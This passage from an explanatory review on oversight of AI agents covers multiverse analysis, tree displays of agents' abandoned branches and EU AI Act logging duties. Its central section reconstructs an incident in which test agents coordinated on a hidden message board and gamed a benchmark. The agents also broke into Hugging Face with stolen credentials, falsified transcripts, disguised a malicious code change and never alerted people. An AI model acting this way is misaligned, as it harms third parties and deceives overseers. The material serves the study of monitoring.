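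Some evidence suggests that their sample is reasonable. About 80% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents had also used. When the researchers rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4, the new m-values agreed with the old ones on 93% of decisions about whether a human analysis was in the extreme 5%. Balaji and colleagues found that adding the human analyses to their map changed it only moderately, but a large change was hardly possible with only 19 human analyses among 223.

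These checks are fairly weak. Two analyses can use the same type of model and differ in every other important way. The two sets of agents had the same instructions, so their agreement shows that the m-value doesn't depend much on which of the two language models is used, but it doesn't show that either set matches what human experts would do. Bertran and colleagues point out that language models may share blind spots from their training data, and they consider it an open question how much agents' analyses overlap with humans'.

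The sample also gives equal weight to every model that passed review. The agents had instructions to vary their choices widely, for example by fitting some models with no adjustments. An expert might accept such a model as a first look but never report it as the main finding. If many of these models lie far from the center, they widen the range and make a selected result look ordinary, while if they cluster near zero, a careful analysis may look extreme. The mix of personas can also affect how unusual a result looks. One third of the runs were neutral and two thirds had strong views, and nobody knows whether real analysts divide that way.

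An evaluator can test how much a result depends on the decisions a team left undocumented, instead of sampling every analysis that might be defensible. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so in that case the undocumented decisions made little difference. This test avoids having to decide which other methods are defensible, but it can't show whether the team chose its method for the result it gave.

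A good map of the analyses would also help someone who wanted to mislead. From the choices behind a model, Miao and colleagues could predict whether it would find a positive or a negative effect with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A user with such predictions could pick an analysis predicted to give the desired answer, tell an agent to run only that one, and submit a log that contains nothing else. With this risk in mind, Balaji and colleagues designed their viewer to show how much each fork contributes to the differences between results, but not which option raises or lowers a result. The m-value could still flag a result chosen this way if the result were extreme enough, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the user found it.

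## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident from agents' transcripts

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI searched jointly across more than a thousand runs, whereas the runs that Miao and colleagues pooled were separate from one another. When one agent dropped a lead, another could pick it up from a message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research organization Redwood Research, reconstructs the joint search from the agents' transcripts.

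### The incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. On July 8, some of them noticed that they could send messages through a software store they all used, and one agent started what became the main message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, most about ways to cheat on the test. On July 11, one agent found a way into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

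About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were operating with reduced safeguards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehavior and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. The evidence was in the transcripts throughout, often in blunt terms. One agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" when it found the board.

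### The evidence

Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Most of the copy's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced the entries together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The number of transcripts grew with each visit.

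| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| August 5 and 6 | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90%, by METR's estimate |

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as how many there were. It had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, which is more likely to find agents that attacked than agents that stayed out. For the last visit, it searched for any agent that had interacted with the board. Only the second kind of search can support a figure such as "about 700 of 1,200 joined", because it also finds agents that used the board but stayed out.

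To measure what was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that sent each one. On the last visit, it found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But with 93 exact matches in a sample of only 100, the transcripts could plausibly contain anywhere from 86% to 97% of that activity. The test also starts from messages, so it can't detect an agent that joined the attack without writing to the board.

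Two of the six messages without a matching action came from an agent whose working environment had reset. The reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. The agent later wrote about seeing messages it didn't remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Such a reset makes the agent backtrack without choosing to, and the abandoned branch survives only in records kept outside the transcript.

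### Following a lead from one agent to another

The attack on Hugging Face began on July 9, when the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, a different agent found some exposed on the internet. It failed to get much further that day, but early on July 11 it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

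Someone who read only one late transcript would see an agent receive a working method and use it, but not where the method came from. In the terms of the earlier table for agent B, a branch's parent could be in another agent's transcript. The investigators therefore traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received an assignment that led back to the same coordinating agent. That coordinator had inherited its notes from the agent that started the board, which had the same task but less budget left.

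Such links were easy to misread because the set of transcripts was incomplete. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators first took for a stage of a large joint project. On the third visit, they learned it was an agent's name.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't recover these within its time and computing limits. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example because it had run a command that prints the date. Between two such moments, they assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long:

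t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁).

Here n is the position of the entry whose time t is unknown, and n₁ and n₂ are the positions of the entries with known times t₁ and t₂. Suppose an agent sees 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so the estimate is 10:10. If the command right after entry 200 ran for 20 minutes, entry 220 came at about 10:23, and the estimate is 13 minutes early.

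The investigators checked the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbors. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together and the errors are largest where known times are sparse. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes. The estimates are precise enough to chart activity by the hour, but not always to establish which of two agents had an idea first.

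The investigators then counted each hour's messages by topic, using a language model to assign the topics because most messages made little sense without the surrounding transcript. The model couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. This share is higher than 700 out of 1,200, presumably because the larger total includes agents whose runs had already ended or had only just begun.

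Activity dropped sharply early on July 12, when a large number of runs ended at the same moment, around 01:30. METR thinks some outside process probably stopped them, although it didn't check the ends of those transcripts. On a chart, the drop could look as if the agents had given up, so a log should record whether an agent closed a branch or something else ended the run.

### What the transcripts added

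Many of the agents that began looking for other routes had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. The agent that started the board had concluded that its own task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the faulty code, and its first message asked for ideas. METR doesn't report how often agents with solvable tasks looked for other routes, so it's unknown how much having an impossible task contributed.

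The agents also rejected a branch that would have worked. Within hours of the first message, they had learned how to generate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Many spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't running. This resembles the false rejections that Li and colleagues found in puzzles.

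That belief helps explain the attack. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. An automated reader labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one label.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
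| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The reader judged that about 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other agents' records. Early accounts of the incident, such as The Decoder's, reported instead that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, which is a natural conclusion from what they took. The transcripts support METR's explanation better, but not decisively. Nearly all the agents mentioned both motives, records of other runs could serve either one, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

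Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This finding comes from samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which are enough to show that such reasoning was common but too few to estimate its frequency precisely.

Ethical objections seldom changed what the agents did. METR documents one agent that refused outright to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents didn't soon join the attack, but some of them may have been busy with other work rather than refusing.

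No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The table compares these findings with what an overseer could have learned from an outcome record, meaning the test scores and the known damage.

| Finding | Outcome record | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
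| Some tasks were impossible | Failed tasks | Agents concluded that a task was impossible, then looked for other routes |
| Agents had a flag that would have passed | At most a pass or a fail | They held it back because of a false belief about the scorer |
| Agents knew that the attack was out of scope | The attack | Their reasons for continuing |
| One agent refused to join | Nothing | The refusal and the reason for it |
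| Most attackers wanted to learn about the scorer | Stolen data, which suggests theft of answers | The intended use of the data |
| A few agents considered alerting a person | No alert | The idea and why they dropped it |

An outcome record would have missed everything in the last column. With enough scores, OpenAI might have noticed, as Kirgis and colleagues did with τ-Bench, that no agent ever solved certain tasks, but it still wouldn't have known that agents were going elsewhere because of those tasks.

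### Reading with a model that had taken part

Many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long. If the average were three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 working years to finish all 1,300. The investigators instead used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

They searched the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or alerting people.

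1. GPT-5.6 Sol read each section of a transcript and listed the entries that showed the behavior, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5.
2. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up their context and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read parts of the reports and checked some of the original passages.

The third step was the bottleneck. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to use much of the results from three of the twelve searches. They had to trust the agents on many points they couldn't check.

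That trust was sometimes misplaced. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that considered alerting people returned ten cases, some of them false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues' advice to validate automated readers against human labels applies here too, but six days left little time to follow it.

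GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how well they coordinated.

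The same model had also powered some of the attackers. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had. Having a model from another developer repeat some of the searches would have been a useful check, since it would be less likely to have the same bias.

Someone reading transcripts while agents are still running only has to notice that something is wrong, not reconstruct four days of events. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes more monitoring of agents' reasoning in its plan of action.

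### What the investigators couldn't see

The investigators saw little from before July 7 or after July 13. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only that week. METR gives the official start date as June 26 but reports that nearly all its transcripts are from July 7 or later. The one earlier transcript, from June 26, shows an agent discovering a message board that already existed. OpenAI wiped that board on July 6 when it replaced the software store.

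The reconstruction covers only the middle of a longer series of events, so it can't explain how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. After July 13, agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.

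Even within the chosen week, the record has gaps. Some transcripts stop early, and agents exchanged some messages outside the main board. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which is a reason to store such records where any change can be detected.

The public report contains less than the investigators saw, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It cut details about how it had trained the internal model, how many tokens agents could use and how often resets happened. It also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. Paraphrases replaced some of the others, including the reasoning of the agent that refused to join. METR marks these passages and states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, though outsiders cannot verify this.

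### Access for outside investigators

Shortly before the investigation, METR listed what outside investigators would need after a serious incident. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with the access METR had in this case.

| Access METR recommends | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
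| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None reported, since the effect of training was out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

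Lack of access to the model seriously limited the investigation. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With access, the investigators could have given it solvable tasks, or told it that no scorer would read its transcript, and seen whether it still looked for ways to cheat. The transcripts show what the agents wrote before they acted, but without such experiments the investigators couldn't determine which conditions caused those actions.

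Some readers of the report criticized these terms, saying that the team was too small, that the questions were too narrow, and that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation chooses the dates, redacts the text and decides whether to invite the investigators back. One proposal was to require access by law after severe incidents and give investigators control of their own report, as in aviation.

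METR's own account partly supports the criticism. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it took no payment apart from the free credits and stands by its conclusions. It also praises OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions openly. The extra visits made a large difference because the first two rounds of work relied on transcripts that covered less than a third of the activity. The investigators had asked for broader data after the first visit, but OpenAI decided whether to provide it.

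## Whether people can use a record of branches

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 of credits for automated readers. Most people who come back to a finished run have an hour or two. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for anywhere from under half an hour to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One saw an agent discard promising hypotheses without visible reasoning. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. A third had a whole experiment invalidated by one wrong if-statement, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

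A display of branches could show the discarded hypotheses directly, because they are abandoned branches. The sample limit and the if-statement are faults in work that the agent kept, so the display would show them only if the agent had recorded them as choices.

### How Atlas builds its tree

Atlas is a workspace for reviewing long research runs. A user gives an agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a research goal and a time limit. The agent then works in cycles of five phases. It looks for new angles, chooses which to pursue, distills what it has found, runs a test, and reflects on the cycle.

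The tree has the research goal at its root and one node for each turn the agent takes. In an unattended run, each phase is one turn. The runs in the study averaged 84 minutes and 16 turns, so a typical node covers about five minutes of work. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, which files it used or produced, and how the step was meant to serve the goal.

Each branch has a label showing whether the agent pursued it, deferred it for later, or ruled it out for a stated reason. To keep the tree readable, the overview groups ruled-out branches from the same node into a single tile, and the user can zoom in to see each branch and the reason it was ruled out.

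The agent writes these labels itself. Its instructions require a block of text headed "Decision" that names the option it selected, then lists the alternatives that are still viable as deferred and the rest as ruled out. Suh and colleagues don't report checking the labels against the rest of the transcript.

The instructions give some reason to doubt the labels. In the choosing phase, the agent must list two or three deferred options unless only one path was plausible. An agent that had weighed one alternative might invent a second to fill the list, and both would appear in the tree as options it had considered. The runs averaged 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out ones. An evaluator could check a sample by looking for each option in the part of the transcript that precedes its listing.

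The labels can also leave out real branches. Agent B, which edited a test and then restored it, could finish its job in one turn. Atlas would then draw one node, and the edit would appear on the card only if B mentioned it. An overseer who relied on the tree would see only the abandoned branches that the agent had reported.

One of the instructions would be useful in other logs. If the agent tests an easy hypothesis instead of one that matters more to the goal, it must list the more important one as deferred and explain why it couldn't test that one yet. A reviewer can then see when the agent chose a hypothesis for convenience.

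### One transcript, two displays

Suh and colleagues compared Atlas with a standard workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals, and the same agent carried out one run per goal. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in the standard workspace, and the order varied between researchers.

Both workspaces contained the full transcript, including the agent's notes on deferred and ruled-out branches, and participants could ask the agent for summaries in either. The study therefore compares ways to present a log and doesn't test whether having one helps. Participants had about 20 minutes per run for six tasks, such as finding a decision they would have made differently and judging whether the agent's reasoning was sound. They then rated statements about the experience from 1 to 7.

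The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace (p = 0.0002). The median rating for making sense of the run's outputs was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 with the standard workspace (p = 0.0005). Median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale of 0 to 20 (p = 0.0004). Ratings for connecting the work to the research goal improved less, and five participants gave both workspaces the same score. Thirteen of the 14 participants preferred Atlas overall.

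Suh and colleagues report medians and p-values, but not standardized effect sizes. They call the rise in participants' confidence about next steps the study's strongest effect because it had the smallest p-value, 0.0001. But with 14 people, the lowest p-value the exact version of their test can produce is 2/2¹⁴, or about 0.0001. The result means that confidence changed in the same direction for all 14 participants, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

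All of these measures are self-reported. For example, a participant could agree with the statement "I could tell which directions the agent considered but did not pursue" after reading a wrong label. Nobody scored whether participants described the run correctly or noticed its faults, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't establish that Atlas makes checking more accurate.

On the confidence scale, which is the most relevant to oversight, participants rated whether they could defend their understanding of the run and would be comfortable building on it. The same agent and instructions produced the runs for both workspaces, so there is no reason to think the runs in Atlas were more reliable. Participants may have been more comfortable because they understood the work better or because the display made it look more orderly, and the ratings can't distinguish between these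 explanations.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, since Atlas added six ways of arranging papers, hypotheses and results. The agent's instructions were to generate exactly four hypotheses per cycle, select two to test, and note what it excluded and why. This suited the tree because it guaranteed labeled alternatives. A coding agent that moves from one error message to the next would leave a much less orderly record.

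The most convincing benefit was that participants found ideas in the record. Eight treated the deferred and ruled-out branches as a list of things they could try next, and one immediately decided that the next experiment would follow a direction the agent had declined. This use hardly depends on accurate labels, because an alternative that the agent invented to fill its list may still be worth trying. But an overseer who wants to know what the agent actually considered needs accurate labels.

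### A week of ordinary use

Six of the participants then used Atlas in their own research for one to six hours each over about a week. One said that the ruled-out branches and the record of decisions were the most useful part. Another thought from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

That is the only case Suh and colleagues describe from the deployment in which the tree corrected a participant's mistaken view of a run. It shows that a branch display can reveal a fault that a summary hides, but it doesn't show how many similar faults the six participants missed. Two participants looked for the reasoning behind a branching decision and didn't find it. Suh and colleagues conclude that the tree should record the criteria for each choice as well as the choice.

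### Showing people the analyses they didn't get

*Agentic Path Maps* measured both how people felt about a display and whether seeing alternatives changed their judgments. Its 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a fight between groups of capuchin monkeys affects who wins.

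1. The participant moved a line to show the relationship they expected, and set a range of plausible alternatives around it.
2. For one question, they saw a single analysis with an extreme result. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest results) or all nine.
3. With the results hidden again, they gave a new estimate and range.

The main measure was the weight that a participant gave to the extreme result:

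weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

Someone who expects an effect of 2, sees a result of 10 and settles on 6 has a weight of (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. When participants saw several analyses, the formula used the displayed result they moved toward.

The table compares seeing several analyses with seeing one. In the study, a standardized effect of 0.2 counts as medium and 0.4 as very large. The last column gives the estimated probability that each effect has the sign shown.

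| Outcome | Change | Standardized effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | 0.28 lower | −0.63 | 99.9% |
| Distance between final estimate and middle analysis | 0.95 lower, in standardized units | −0.38 | 96% |
| Width of the plausible range | 2% of the scale wider | 0.09 | 74% |
| Reviewing time | 138 seconds longer | 0.96 | Almost 100% |
| Mental effort due to the task's complexity (1 to 9) | 0.67 higher | 0.40 | 99% |
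| Mental effort due to the display (1 to 9) | 0.41 higher | 0.31 | 95% |
| Effort that helps learning (1 to 9) | 0.18 higher | 0.17 | 82% |

Seeing alternatives made people less likely to adopt an extreme result, though it took them about two more minutes and more effort. It mostly changed their estimates and hardly changed how uncertain they were. Participants who saw several results had good reason to widen their ranges, because the researchers had chosen datasets whose defensible results ran from positive to negative.

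Showing nine analyses instead of three had smaller and less certain effects, mostly in the same direction. Showing nine may also have reduced the effort that helps people learn, so a short selection could be better. Someone would then have to choose the alternatives, and an agent that chose them could leave out the awkward ones.

Participants rarely thought of alternatives without help. When asked what they would do next, only six named a specific alternative model or adjustment. This is the best argument for displaying branches, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's path probably won't think of others.

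The experiment made a large effect likely because the single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine, while people who saw several always saw the middle result. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by removing extreme weights. More importantly for oversight, neither question had a correct answer, so the study couldn't measure whether participants caught mistakes. Human experts had specified the alternative analyses for a benchmark and an agent ran them, so they weren't branches that an agent had abandoned. An agent could have taken these paths, but they are probably sounder than many that a real agent tries and drops.

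### When another model draws the graph

A second model could describe an agent's branches if the agent shouldn't do it itself. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate monitor model to turn a research agent's reports into a graph while the agent works. The monitor decides which earlier steps each new step depends on. A program then rejects any entry with a missing parent or a circular link, and nobody can edit entries once the program has added them.

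Unlike the Atlas study, this one checked the display's accuracy. Five experts reviewed seven runs and judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links to be correct. Though few, the errors matter for branches because when an agent started a new branch late in a long run, the monitor sometimes attached it to the last step of the previous branch, which made two independent attempts look like one sequence. The monitor also depends on the agent's reports, and the agent's instructions exclude exploratory work and debugging from them, so the graph can omit most of the dead ends even when 96% of the links it contains are correct.

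On average, the experts rated the graph 4.3 out of 5 for usability and rated working from raw logs and code 2.5. One of the ratings for raw logs is 0.8, which is below the scale's minimum of 1, so the size of the difference is doubtful. The run with the most nodes, 23, got only 2 out of 5 for both usability and ease of interpretation. Gao and colleagues say a graph with hundreds of nodes would need ways to collapse and group them.

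IBM's *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) displays an agent's run as a list of turns instead of a tree of branches. Each turn has a thought, an action and an observation, and users can mark thoughts and actions as good or bad. Desmond and colleagues consider trees harder to visualize and understand, but they report no user study, so it is unclear whether their list helps people more than a tree would.

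### Confidence without better checking

People can feel that they are overseeing an agent without being able to catch its mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates perceived oversight, which is how well people think they are checking, from how they check and whether their checking works. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in ways that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. The Atlas ratings measure perceived oversight.

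In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three displays on runs that contained real errors. Twelve participants judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly by browsing the web. One display showed the agent's steps as a flowchart, another linked claims in a written answer to screenshots, and the third listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each participant saw two wrong answers and one right answer per display.

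| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written answer linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The flowchart is the most tree-like of these displays, and participants caught the fewest errors with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is weak evidence against flowcharts, since each display came with different questions and the percentages for wrong answers are based on only 23 judgments each. The flowchart also showed only the path the agent took, and showing abandoned branches might have prompted more doubt. Some participants asked to see alternative paths and information that the agent looked for but didn't find.

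The researchers then combined the best features into a new interface and tested it with 12 participants. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are imprecise because the study was so small, but they are a reason to be cautious about Atlas, whose participants also reported less effort and more confidence.

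A tidy display can also repeat an agent's false claims. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the three displays by hand, they marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Atlas has the same weakness wherever its tree relies on the agent's labels. A reviewer who sees "ruled out" with a sensible reason may be less likely to open the transcript than one who sees no label.

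A display that helps reviewers find more faults can still let more faults through if it makes reviewers more confident. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 faulty runs. With only the transcript, they find 10 faults, accept 4 runs, and are unsure about the other 6, which they pass to a colleague who finds the faults. With a tree, they find 12 faults, accept 7 runs, and pass on only 1, so 3 more faulty runs get through.

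### How to test whether a branch display helps

None of these studies put known faults into abandoned branches and counted how many of the faults people found. An experiment could do this by giving several groups of reviewers the same runs, full transcripts and time limit, but a different display for each group.

| Added to the transcript | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How many faults people find without help |
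| A written list of the abandoned branches | Whether gathering the branches in one place is enough |
| A tree with the agent's own labels | Whether the tree's layout adds anything to the list |
| The same tree with labels that people have corrected | How much harm wrong labels do |

The list should also use the agent's own labels, so that it differs from the first tree only in layout. Half of the runs should be sound, because otherwise a display that makes people suspicious of everything would look like a success. Some faults should be in the result and others in branches the agent dropped, such as an order it never canceled or a working method it rejected for a false reason. In a few runs, the fault should be a wrong label from the agent, such as "finished" for an experiment whose data never arrived.

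Reviewers would judge each run, point to any fault and rate their confidence. The main results would be the share of faults they found, how often they reported a fault in a sound run, and how confident they were when they missed one. Asking reviewers which display they preferred would add little.

Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above. If reviewers find 40% of the faults with the transcript alone and 60% with a tree, researchers need about 95 judgments of faulty runs per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reviewer judges four faulty runs, that requires at least 24 people per display, or 96 across all four displays. The actual number would be higher because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

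## Keeping the record: law, retention, privacy and integrity

A reviewer can use a record of branches only if someone made it, kept it and left it unchanged. The EU's 2024 AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but only for high-risk AI systems, which it defines mainly by their use. These include systems that identify people remotely by their faces, screen or rank job applicants, or serve as safety components in regulated products. A coding agent such as agent B would usually fall outside this category.

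### What the AI Act requires

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
2. helping the provider, the company that develops the system, to monitor it once it is on the market
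3. helping the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the results. The list doesn't include searches that found no match, which are the closest thing to dead ends in such a system.

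The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers.

The words "under their control" could exclude much of an agent's search. A company that builds a hiring agent on another firm's model may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. The raw text stays with the model's developer. Because that developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring system, the text may fall outside both duties.

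None of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is a safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
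| System already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order some operators to retain all the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. After an incident, such an order could preserve the records of an agent's abandoned branches, if the operator still has them.

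### Whether an abandoned branch is an event

Article 12 covers events relevant to any of its three purposes, so a branch can qualify even if the agent later dropped it. The article doesn't define an event or mention branches, steps or reasoning.

| Abandoned branch | Does Article 12 seem to cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent misspells a database query and corrects it | Probably not |
| It ranks every applicant over 50 last, then discards the ranking | Probably, because the agent might keep such a ranking next time |
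| It emails rejections, then switches to a different ranking | Yes, because the branch affected real applicants |

This is an interpretation of the text. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court can have tested the interpretation in a case about that duty.

Some commercial pages suggest a broader duty than Article 12 imposes. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* advertises a product that logs "every inference step" in a form nobody can alter. Such a log might well satisfy Article 12, but the Article doesn't require logs to record every step or be protected against changes. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12* tells operators that their logs must be sufficient to reconstruct what the system did at the time of an alleged failure. The official text requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which may mean a full reconstruction for some systems but not for all.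 Agent Liability EU's page also cites Article 26(5) for the retention period, which is in Article 26(6).

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* offers a more practical reading, in which engineers log each inference (each time the model processes an input). If a developer logged every model call an agent makes this way, the log would capture most abandoned branches as a side effect, but not any reasoning that the model's developer hides.

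A technical standard could settle some of these questions. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been working on one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. In the EU, following a standard gives a company a presumption of compliance only if it is a harmonized standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, so publication by ISO and IEC would not be enough. Following common specifications, which the European Commission can adopt itself, also gives a company that presumption.

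### A chain of three records

Hashes can reveal whether someone has changed a log. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, called a hash, that almost certainly changes if the text does. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the current record and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function. The example below hashes the records of agent B's three attempts with a toy function that is easy to check by hand. It adds up the letters in the record (a = 1, z = 26), adds seven times the previous hash, and keeps the last three digits.

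| Record | Letter total | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "patch caller" | 99 | 7 × 0 + 99 = 99 | 099 |
| 2. "edit test" | 102 | 7 × 99 + 102 = 795 | 795 |
| 3. "fix function" | 141 | 7 × 795 + 141 = 5,706 | 706 |

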